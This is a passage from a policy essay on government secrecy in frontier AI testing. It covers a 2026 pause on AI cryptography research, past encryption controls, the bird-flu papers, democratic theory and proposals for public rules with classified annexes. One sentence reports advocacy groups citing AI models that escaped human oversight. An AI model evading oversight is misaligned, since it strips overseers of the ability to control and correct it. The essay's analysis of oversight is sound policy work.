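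Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast broadcast the same Sunday. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his remarks at length. Altman argued that people who design new encryption have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks may also work on older encryption. Defensive work is therefore hard to separate from offensive work, and someone has to decide where it happens and "who sees what when". Altman thought the government was right to claim that decision because cryptography matters so much to national security.

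This defends the government's right to decide but does not commit Altman to every decision the NSA might make. In the joint statement, his company had endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, fully supports leaving the choice to the government, though he expects every available option to carry big risks.

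The episode partly supports the argument about sharing, because the companies told officials about discoveries they could have kept to themselves. But the government then asked them to stop, and a company that expects such a request has less reason to report its next discovery, or to look for one. The government's response may discourage openness more than confidentiality encourages it.

### Mathematics outside the rule

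The main objection to the pause is that other people can find the same mathematics. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, predicting that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. Goldwasser (2026) makes a more careful argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for founding work in cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, welcomes caution about disclosing dangerous discoveries but objects to slowing discovery itself, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories.

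History supports Goldwasser, although secrecy has sometimes delayed outsiders for a long time. Between 1970 and 1974, three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency, worked out public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. American academics who knew nothing of this published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. Outsiders took about sixteen years to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. Neither rediscovery depended on a leak, so a clearance rule could not have prevented them.

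The delay would probably be much shorter now. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. On those figures, the company has lost about two-thirds of its lead, if Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems. Mowshowitz expects openly available Chinese models to take closer to twelve months to make such discoveries, in which case the pause has used up about a sixth of that time.

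Mowshowitz also rejects Soghoian's slogan, because governments have restricted some kinds of mathematical work for decades and can largely do so in practice. He thinks that halting the top three laboratories might gain anything from a few months to a year or two. But a halt would leave nobody on the American side knowing in advance what will break or when, and would make it harder to persuade banks and software companies to hurry. That seems the right way to describe the choice. A pause is useful if people spend the time replacing weak encryption, but they will do that better if they know which encryption is weak.

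### The encryption controls of the 1990s

According to Reuters, a clearance requirement for AI code-breaking would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. At that time, the government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. American companies could sell any encryption they liked at home, but they generally got easy approval to export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message from the exportable version of Netscape's browser by trying keys on about 120 workstations for eight days.

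In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for domestic use. It offered strong encryption, but government agencies would hold spare keys and could decrypt messages when authorised. The NSA designed the chip's cipher, which was classified. Officials let five outside cryptographers examine the cipher, and they reported finding no significant weakness. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part of the system that gave agencies their access. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, treats this as evidence that the government's own safeguards can create weaknesses. The administration eventually abandoned the chip. The cleared reviewers were not wrong about the cipher, which was the subject of their report. Blaze found a flaw elsewhere because he had a working device and was free to choose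 what to examine.

The export rules failed because the knowledge was already abroad. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread overseas soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The rules covered software but exempted printed books, so MIT Press published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition back into a computer. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. A National Research Council study also advised relaxing the controls, and in January 2000 the government largely did. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak keys the old rules had required for export, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

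The comparison makes the case against the NSA's present plans look slightly stronger than it is. In the 1990s the government tried to restrict programs that anyone could copy and that thousands of people already had. The findings of 2026 are unpublished, and apparently only a few people at two companies and in the government know them. Making similar findings may take a very capable model and a lot of computing power. The NSA therefore has a better chance of keeping them secret for a year than it ever had of restricting PGP. But its proposed limits on commercial users look more like the old export rules, because a determined user could switch to a foreign model.

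Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, adds a reason to be wary of letting an agency see new weaknesses first. Documents leaked in 2013 exposed a secret NSA effort to undermine encryption, including its influence on a federal standard for generating keys. The standards agency later withdrew the algorithm. An agency that sees every new weakness first can warn the public about it or use it, and it takes outsiders a long time to tell which it is doing.

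### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, two bird flu studies seriously tested the argument that details instruct attackers. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health, separately altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

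The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel made up mainly of outside scientists, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the work to do harm. Its advice was public and not binding. The board did not propose hiding that the experiments had been done or that they had succeeded.

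Over the next three months this compromise proved hard to carry out. Public-health laboratories needed the details to look for the same mutations in wild birds, so officials had to find a way of giving the full papers to selected people. Export-control and freedom-of-information law both made this difficult, and officials could not devise a workable method in time. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the participants, mostly flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier also explained that his altered virus was less deadly than many people had supposed; none of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died.

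The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members read the revised manuscripts, questioned both scientists, heard unpublished information about flu surveillance and received a classified briefing from the intelligence agencies. They voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. In their public statement, they explained that the revised papers did not appear to give information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations might improve surveillance. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

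The board did not disclose what was in the briefing, so outsiders cannot tell how many votes it changed. The secret evidence may have mattered a great deal, but much of the publicly known change between December and March was ordinary scientific clarification, which the board could have had earlier by questioning Fouchier. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's details, complained afterwards that the organisers had slanted the March meeting toward publication. No known attack has used the papers, which is mildly reassuring but does not prove that the majority was right.

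For AI, the case supports the worry about publishing details, but it also shows that a danger that looks obvious on paper can prove smaller when questioned. Secrecy about a software flaw can end once people install the fix, an advantage the flu papers lacked because human lungs have no comparable repair.

### Details, rules and outcomes

The flu board's first advice separated the method from the result, and the same separation helps with AI. Information about AI risk can be divided into details, rules and outcomes. Details include test questions, working attacks and the identity of sources. Rules cover which companies must submit a model, who decides and on what grounds. Outcomes are facts such as a model crossing the threshold, a company halting research or a common cipher turning out to be weak.

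The danger of instructing attackers justifies hiding details, often until the weakness is repaired. It hardly ever justifies hiding rules such as those in the August framework. Whether it justifies hiding outcomes is a harder question. Naming a weak cipher tells attackers where to look, and even the news that someone has succeeded suggests that the search is worth the money. This is a reason to delay an announcement while defenders prepare, but delay can also cause alarm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people online responded to the missing details with dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure. By contrast, Anthropic published its papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, and within days Goldwasser could explain publicly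 why the attack in them was far beyond any existing machine. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the withheld findings may be more dangerous.

To protect a test from memorisation, officials need to keep its questions secret, and perhaps its exact passing score. They could still publish the kinds of ability the test measures and, in most cases, whether a named model passed. They might occasionally have to hide a result to protect an intelligence source, if only that source could have revealed it. A test of an American company's model on a government computer normally involves no such source.

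The argument about developers' willingness to share needs the most evidence because it could cover almost anything a company might prefer to keep quiet, including a failed test or its place on the list of trusted partners. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their own findings existed, and VandeHei reports that all three companies welcomed the NSA's public guidance. Secret rules probably discourage sharing, as they did in August, when the smaller companies could not tell what they would be joining. The NSA's expertise is a reason to let it run the tests, but has no bearing on what it should publish afterwards.

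The democratic argument is weakest as a defense of hiding rules or outcomes, because elected leaders answer to people who need to know roughly what was done in their name. There was a fair reason to keep the cryptography pause quiet in October, since announcing it would have shown every rival where to look. That reason mostly disappeared on 2 December, when the government itself announced the discoveries. There would be even less reason to keep a clearance rule for cryptographers secret, since they would have to know what it required of them.

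## The case for deciding in public

People who want AI risk judged in public mostly accept that working attacks should stay secret. They object to a small group deciding in private which dangers matter and how much danger is acceptable. They see these as moral choices and believe that technical knowledge gives nobody special authority to make them.

### Dahl's argument against guardians

The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl made this case about nuclear weapons in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* and condensed it in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile under military rule. He called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship" and traced the idea to Plato. Nuclear weapons seemed to him the best case for guardianship, because few subjects are as complex and no other could kill so many people.

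Guardians would need moral understanding, knowledge of how the world works, and the will to pursue the public good over their own. Dahl doubted that nuclear experts had the moral understanding. A strategist's training helps in estimating how many people would die if the United States destroyed Soviet cities in revenge for losing its own, but not in deciding whether to kill them. Dahl suspected that such training might even dull a person's moral sense.

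He also thought experts knew less about the world than they supposed, because their plans rest on assumptions that no one has tested scientifically. For example, the United States fitted its missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. Critics using little more than common sense correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads.

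Dahl's discussion of risk applies most directly to AI. He imagined two strategies for dealing with nuclear war. The first would probably prevent war indefinitely, but if it failed, nearly every American would die. The second made war more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. Experts might estimate the odds, but no expertise can determine which gamble is better. Setting a threshold for AI models involves a similar choice. A low threshold delays tools that hospitals could use to repair their software, while a high one gives attackers the same tools sooner. The NSA's testers may be able to estimate how many extra break-ins a model would cause, but they have no special knowledge of how many break-ins are worth accepting to get access a month earlier.

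Dahl was attacking rulers whom people could remove only by revolution, and he treated the abuse of delegated power as a separate problem. The NSA director holds delegated power, so Dahl's argument doesn't apply outright to the cleared group. But it does apply to power that voters cannot in practice take back, and voters are unlikely to take back a power if they can't tell how officials have used it.

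Some critics reject Dahl's starting point. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others, and questions universal suffrage for that reason. Even if this is true, a security clearance is a poor way to find those people. A person can pass every check on debts, drugs and foreign contacts and still have bad judgment about acceptable risk.

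### Secrets that voters can approve

"Democratic Secrecy" (1999), an essay by the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson, starts from the problem that some policies voters want work only in secret, but voters cannot hold officials to account for what they cannot see. Thompson argued that officials may keep a policy secret if the decision to do so is public and open to debate. For example, a town can argue about whether its police should use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates.

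The June 2026 order partly meets this condition, because President Trump announced in it that the benchmarking would be classified, but Congress did not vote to approve the arrangement. The framework falls further short, because officials decided in private to withhold it and at first gave hardly any reason.

*Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) proposes that courts adopt a stricter remedy for secret legal rules, a constitutional presumption against them that only a clear statement could overcome. This would push the question back into open debate. The presumption might not cover a voluntary framework, which is not law in the ordinary sense. It would be more relevant if officials used export controls against companies that stayed out of the framework.

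### Deep and shallow secrets

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) offers a way to compare secrets without knowing their contents. An agency's photographs of detainees are a shallow secret if people know it is withholding them, and a deep secret if nobody outside the agency suspects they exist. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn this distinction for private disputes. Thompson and Amy Gutmann had applied it to the state, pointing out that citizens can challenge a shallow secret but are at the mercy of the people keeping a deep one.

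Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree and measures it by four things: how many people know of it, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. The kinds of people matter because people with different jobs raise different objections. If CIA officers plan an assassination, telling a few Justice Department lawyers may change the plan, even if the public never hears of it.

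By this test the AI threshold is a shallow secret, because the order announced that there would be a threshold, what it would cover and who would have the main say in setting it before officials had chosen it. It does worse on the kinds of people involved, since most of those with a formal role work in security.

The framework is also a shallow secret, and has become shallower. Reporters described parts of it in August, and the government's October list of withheld records disclosed its title, date and length. Protect Democracy could sue for the framework because it knew the framework existed, though it has not yet obtained it. Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) makes the same point about freedom-of-information requests in general, that people can't easily request records they don't know exist.

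Results for individual models can be much deeper secrets. Officials have published no list of the models they have tested or of those that crossed the threshold. According to Bot Mutiny, the October list's entries on trusted partners refer to "a covered model", so officials had presumably treated at least one model as covered, but outsiders still can't tell which. The pause in cryptography research was an even deeper secret, because from October until December almost nobody outside a few companies and agencies had reason to suspect it.

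Pozen admits that how deep a secret is depends on how broadly one describes it. Everyone knows that the government tests AI models, so at that level no result is a complete surprise. But knowing this would not help Cole, the university researcher without a clearance, question a particular decision. Publishing even an annual count of models tested, covered and delayed would make these secrets shallower without revealing any scores.

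Shallow secrets can still be bad, and Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall, has drawn attention to some that conceal illegal conduct. Pozen's test is more useful for finding where outsiders have no way to object than for deciding whether their objection would be right.

### The critics of 2026

Current critics apply these ideas to the White House's AI testing framework. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues that the purpose of testing is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. A secret test cannot do this, because nobody outside can check who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions make sense. People may suspect favouritism when officials approve a model and a grudge when they block one. Londoño also asks whether a company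 that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage after the government had approved its model.

He is right that a secret review cannot reassure anyone who doesn't already trust the reviewers. But he goes too far in concluding that a framework raising more questions than it answers is worse than none. If the reviewers find a dangerous flaw and persuade the company to fix it, they protect even people who have never heard of the review.

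The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives reasons not to trust them. The administration cut the staff of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had been without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office. The NSA avoided deep cuts, but its leadership went through a political purge in 2025. The center also says that the investor David Sacks, who had left his White House post, reportedly helped stall the order until officials shortened the review from 90 days to 30. Some AI companies made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for regulatory exemptions.

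This argument concerns these officials, and a different administration might deserve more confidence. It is still a reason to oppose the secrecy, because the order gives the same powers to whoever holds the posts next.

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories from across the political spectrum, including Americans for Prosperity, the R Street Institute, Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. A fair-housing alliance and an association of voice actors also signed. The signatories argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needed the text while writing its own AI rules. They conceded that officials might have good reasons to withhold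 parts of it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most technical criticism. According to the paper, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. The federation also objects that without criteria for trusted partners, nobody can assess whether an organisation deserved early access. However, it would prefer the assessors to be research centres that already do secure work for the Defense Department. This would give the NSA a qualified second opinion, but the public would know little more about the results than before.

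Other governments have put more of this in writing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The Act sets out these powers in published articles, and officials may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. RUSI accepts that governments may sometimes need early access, but objects that outsiders cannot see the American criteria.

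### Risks the benchmark does not measure

The classified benchmark measures cyber capability and, however well testers run it, does not cover other dangers. A model might score very low on it and still be able to replace half the staff of a call centre, help police identify everyone at a protest, or give its owner an overwhelming advantage over competitors.

Officials tend to act on what they measure. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that outsiders will have trouble telling whether the threshold responds to threats beyond those that intelligence agencies prioritise. RUSI describes the wider process as securitisation, in which treating a subject as an urgent threat justifies having fewer decision-makers and less debate. The choice of decision-makers affects which risks get attention, since a codebreaking agency, for example, will naturally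 think of hacking first.

Some evidence suggests that a wider group would have chosen differently. In May, the conservative movement Humans First and around three dozen church leaders asked Trump to act on AI. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*, their concerns included election integrity and biosecurity as well as cyberattacks and the financial system. Rocco's press release for the September letter, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, added the workforce and children's wellbeing. A week later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards and independent evaluations, citing models that had escaped human oversight.

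Each of these groups chose its own causes, and their lists don't amount to a common view. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) observes that the September coalition agreed on process rather than substance. Its members might argue for a year over how to design a benchmark, but hardly any of them would have tested only for hacking.

A defender of the order can reply that a test of hacking is not meant to measure unemployment. Job losses depend on what employers do, and a laboratory cannot observe them before a model is released. Labour and privacy law may also deal with such harms better. This is partly right, but testers could measure some of the underlying abilities, such as how much of a clerk's work a model completes without help, or how often it identifies the author of an anonymous post. Rocco also describes the framework as the only federal check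 on models before deployment. If so, a risk left out of it gets no federal check at that stage.

Concentrated power is a harder risk to judge because the review itself may add to it. Companies chosen for early access gain a head start, which a better hacking test would not detect. People outside the chosen group are the most likely to notice that advantage, but they have the least information.

The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* recounts how secrecy around French nuclear tests in Polynesia helped make possible the radioactive poisoning of thousands of civilians. Those civilians had no part in deciding which effects of the tests mattered. Foreigners are in a similar position with American AI. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single country can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because people everywhere would suffer from their use. If the United States published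 its criteria for judging AI risk, a Kenyan or a German still couldn't vote on them, but could object to specific criteria.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

American law already requires some expert groups to work in public. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, many groups with outside members that advise the President or an agency must announce their meetings, normally admit the public, keep minutes and make their papers available. Their members must represent a fair balance of points of view, which affects which risks a group thinks to measure. Officials can close the parts of a meeting that deal with classified matters.

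The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and campaign group, used the Act to challenge an earlier attempt to make AI policy in private. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. The commission heard briefings and developed recommendations behind closed doors, and EPIC sued in September 2019 for its records and access to its meetings.

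In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, because Congress had set it up as an independent body within the executive branch. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this argument on 1 June 2020 and held that the commission also had to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

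The commission began holding public meetings online that July and posted papers from them. EPIC also obtained internal records under the first ruling. These included slides from May 2019 on China's technology industry, which described state surveillance as one of the first and best customers for AI. Outsiders could now ask how far the commission wanted the United States to compete on those terms. But the second ruling came after the commission had sent Congress its interim report and a first set of quarterly recommendations, too late to open the early meetings to the public.

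The same route would probably not open up the 2026 process. The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, and the order assigns its decisions to officials. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that outsiders who attend such a group's meetings do not bring it under the Act unless they have a vote or a veto. The companies that saw the framework in August seem to have had neither. The Act also lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt that office's advisory committees on national security grounds, and the current director leads the administration's AI task force. EPIC won because Congress had chosen to seek advice from a standing group of outsiders, so critics of the present system would first have to persuade someone to create such a group.

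### Whether the public can judge the evidence

Dahl wanted experts to advise, with the public in charge, and he did not deny that some judgments need specialist knowledge. His position offers a response to the objection that most people can't interpret a hacking benchmark, don't know whether a score of 60 is alarming, and might be swayed more by a frightening headline than by the result.

The public can judge a decision without everyone reading the evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records allows outside experts, courts and journalists to check the government's work. Few patients can analyse a drug trial, but they benefit when outside doctors can. Cole could check the government's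 AI decisions in the same way if he had similar criteria or records to work from.

Open argument has faults too. Dahl quotes John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, complaining of distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on fanaticism. If experts like that argue in public, ordinary people have to choose between partisans. Organised groups and companies with lobbyists also tend to dominate open discussion. The 28 organisations that wrote to Trump are not the public either, though they represent more kinds of people than the companies invited in August.

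A more serious difficulty is that developers release new models so often that a public debate over each one is impractical. The public could instead debate once, in advance, which risks to test for and which trade-offs to accept, and leave officials to judge each model's test results on that basis.

### What openness tells an attacker

The other main objection to deciding in public is that openness helps attackers. The Next Web considers this the administration's best argument, because a published framework could reveal what reviewers check and what they miss. Publishing test questions or unrepaired flaws does carry this risk.

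The case for secrecy is much weaker for the matters critics most want to discuss. As The Next Web points out, an attacker learns little from knowing that a review exists, who conducts it and how long it takes. If naming the risks under test were dangerous, the order would not have named cyber capabilities. Someone who wants to misuse a released model can try it to see what it does, and gains almost nothing from learning that the government also tested its effect on clerical work.

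Officials can also answer a question in separate public and classified parts. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) asked the administration for its standards for restricting advanced models. The senators requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

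## The case for public rules, secret details and cleared outsiders

Supporters of a third position accept that officials should test dangerous models before release and keep some of the findings secret. But they want the government to publish its rules and decisions, and to let some people from outside the government and the AI companies examine what it withholds. The unclassified reply with a classified annex that the senators requested in August is an example of this approach on a small scale.

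### De Mooy's five questions

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for dividing public from secret information. De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, concedes that reviewing models before release is reasonable, since governments have done the same for decades with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Her test for such a review is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it.

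De Mooy would leave the tests classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director decides whether a model is covered. A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

The June order allows up to 30 days for a review, but does not settle what starts that period or whether officials can extend it. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the company may release the model unless officials name a legal power to stop it. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons.

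By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations had early access at the start of August. She calls this industrial policy without accountability, because researchers, small firms and campaign groups will never have the standing to negotiate access.

If a developer thinks a decision is wrong, she would give it a written account of the evidence and reasoning, with narrow redactions. The developer would also be told how the restriction could be lifted and could appeal to a different government authority.

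De Mooy asks for public yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. She also asks for an unclassified summary for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they kept failing to report, the scheme would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

Some of this goes beyond openness, since the government could publish every rule and still refuse to hear appeals. The automatic release at the end of the period is the most debatable part, because testers might find something alarming on the 29th day. De Mooy's fixed delay deals with this reasonably well, provided officials can't keep renewing it.

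### Publishing a threshold

De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the United States has published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that bring a product under its rules, so exporters could look them up, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified tests.

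The existing thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model. An earlier federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 uses the same figure. The European Union uses 10²⁵. A company can estimate a model's training computation before training begins. De Mooy treats this measure only as a screen, because better methods can produce the same ability with less computation, and further training that takes little computation can add abilities not reflected in the original count.

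Companies also design products to stay within a published limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China, based partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and could sell it until the government rewrote the rule a year later.

Slowing a chip makes it at least somewhat less useful, but training a model to fail three questions on a hacking test leaves it just as dangerous as before. The government should therefore publish an AI threshold as a description, such as "can break into a typical company network without human help", and keep the exact score secret. Developers could then predict most cases and ask officials about the rest, as the June order already allows.

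### One review from beginning to end

Suppose an invented company, Tern, has trained a model called Tern 5. The public rule covers any closed model that can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and exploit it without human help. Tern thinks its model qualifies and hands it to the testers on 1 March. The model completes 31 of their 50 break-in tasks, which is above the secret threshold of 25. During one task it finds a previously unknown flaw in software that hospitals use to store records. On 20 March officials decide to delay the release by a month so that the software's maker can fix the flaw.

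| | Public notice | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the review | The model may be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws | The 50 tasks and the threshold of 25 |
| Finding | Above the threshold | 31 tasks completed, with a record of each attempt |
| Decision | Delay until 20 April, then release unless officials invoke a named law | Estimates of how quickly hospitals will install the repair |
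| Grounds | A software maker needs time to repair a flaw | The software's name, the flaw and the working attack |
| Other evidence | Officials also considered intelligence | A report that a foreign group is looking for similar flaws, and its source |
| Appeal | Tern may appeal to another department by 30 March | The full reasoning, for Tern's cleared staff |

Cole, the university researcher without a clearance, could use the public column to argue that a month is too short for hospitals, or to point out that a rival's model got only a week's delay for a similar problem. After 20 April he could test the model himself. Rivera, the contractor with a clearance, could discuss the notice but not the annex with him.

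The notice would also help attackers a little, because it would reveal that a model had just found a serious flaw somewhere. De Mooy's demand for prompt notice is hard to reconcile with giving the software's maker time to repair the flaw. Officials could announce the delay on 20 March and the reasons for it on 20 April. The 2009 classification rules let them tie declassification to an event as well as a date, so they could release the description of the flaw once most hospitals had installed the repair.

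Cole still couldn't tell whether the model had completed 31 tasks, or whether officials had invented the flaw to help a competitor, so he would have to trust whoever had read the annex.

### The 1996 cryptography study

Some defenders of secrecy think a public debate without the annex is worthless because the decision depends on the secret evidence. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, argued this in 1982 while deputy director of the CIA. He wrote that the reasons for protecting technical information are often more sensitive than the information itself, so officials could not publish their case and the public could not usefully review it.

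Congress set up a rough test of this claim in November 1993, when it asked for an independent study of cryptography policy. The National Research Council, part of the US national academies, published the study in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Kenneth Dam, a law professor, chaired the 16-person committee. Its members included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA, and Martin Hellman, one of the academics who had published public-key encryption in 1976. Others came from banking, telecommunications and computer companies. The law requesting the study directed the NSA to cooperate fully.

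Thirteen of the 16 members held clearances, the last granted about five months after the committee first met. The cleared members received several classified briefings. The committee's preface gives one example of what these covered, the intelligence activities of various nations, and explains why that information did not affect the argument. An official deciding how to treat a particular country tomorrow needs to know what that country is doing, but someone designing a general policy needs to know only that some countries will be friendly and others hostile, which is not classified.

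All 13 agreed that the classified details mattered for decisions in specific cases but were "not particularly relevant" to why the policy was the way it was or how it should change. The committee therefore published all its findings and recommendations, with no classified annex. The National Research Council also recommended that Congress and the executive branch make cryptography policy through open discussion. It argued that official secrecy in a matter affecting so many people tends to cause distrust and resistance.

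This was an unusually good answer to officials who tell critics "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". The cleared members had heard what officials knew and still joined in recommending gradually relaxing the export controls. They had deliberately tried to ask the questions that suspicious outsiders would have asked.

The committee admitted that it could not know whether an agency had kept something from it. It thought this unlikely because the agencies had every reason to make their best case, and because several members had long experience of the agencies' classified work and heard nothing that contradicted that experience. But agencies also have reasons to hide their most valuable operations from visitors. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments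 around the world. The CIA owned the company throughout the committee's study. The committee had argued for relaxing the export rules partly because foreign customers might otherwise turn to sellers outside the United States, and the CIA owned one of the best-known of those sellers. The public record does not show whether the cleared members knew. The secret would probably not have changed their advice on commercial software, but it was relevant to the general argument and not just to a particular case.

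### Whether the finding carries over to AI

The 1996 finding applies well to the rules of AI testing. People don't need to see test results to debate which risks to test for, how long a review should last and how to choose trusted partners.

It carries over less well to questions that depend on what unreleased models can do. In 1996 the main technical facts were public, and anyone could calculate how long it would take to break a 40-bit key. In the dispute over AI research on encryption, the most important technical fact is secret. Whether the three companies should pause depends heavily on how close their models and everyone else's are to breaking a common cipher. A public debate could establish what the government should do in each case, but it could not establish how close the models are.

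Cryptography policy changed over years, so the committee, which spent 18 months on its report, could also draw a fairly stable line between general policy and immediate decisions. With AI, one surprising test result might overturn a general policy within weeks.

Another problem with using the study to defend public debate is that only the 13 cleared members could tell that the secrets were not decisive. The three uncleared members and every reader had to take their word for it. Publishing rules and outcomes therefore works much better if trustworthy outsiders can also see the annex.

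### Four ways to bring outsiders in

Existing arrangements for showing outsiders confidential evidence differ in who chooses them, what they see and what they may publish.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | What they see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, a group of scientists who advise US agencies | Its existing members; the government decides on clearances | Classified material on a question that an agency has asked | What the agency releases |
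| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, which employs them | Models under voluntary agreements with companies; classified material if their vetting and job allow it | Selected findings, without sensitive methods or company secrets |
| METR's work at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses the organisation | Internal information, with access close to an employee's | Their own risk assessments, but not everything that they have seen |
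| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Whatever the company agrees to | The reported terms include no duty to publish |

JASON, founded in 1960, is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors with clearances, who spend part of each summer on problems set by government agencies. The members choose their own colleagues, which protects the group from an agency that wants friendlier advisers. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to add three members of its own choosing. JASON refused, and DARPA stopped funding it, though another Pentagon office soon took over the funding.

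The group's study of ageing nuclear weapons shows what such advisers can contribute. The government had estimated that the plutonium cores of American warheads might last 45 to 60 years, which supported its case for a large new factory. JASON examined the weapons laboratories' classified research and concluded in 2006 that most types would last at least a century. The full report stayed secret, but the government released a short summary with that figure, which members of Congress could use when questioning the need for the factory. A similar panel could publish one sentence on whether the NSA's threshold for AI models made sense.

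JASON's weakness is that the agency controls whether a study is published. The 1996 committee drew on JASON's August 1993 study of encryption and privacy but had to list it as unpublished. JASON also can't examine whatever it likes, because an agency must first ask it a question. It is a good model for outside review when the government wants to be checked.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has recruited many of its staff from universities and AI laboratories, but they are civil servants, so they are outsiders only to the companies and the intelligence agencies. In its job adverts, the institute has required a basic check of identity, work history and criminal record, preferred candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and asked for higher clearance for some posts. A chemist who writes harmless test questions can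 therefore start with much less vetting than a colleague who handles intelligence.

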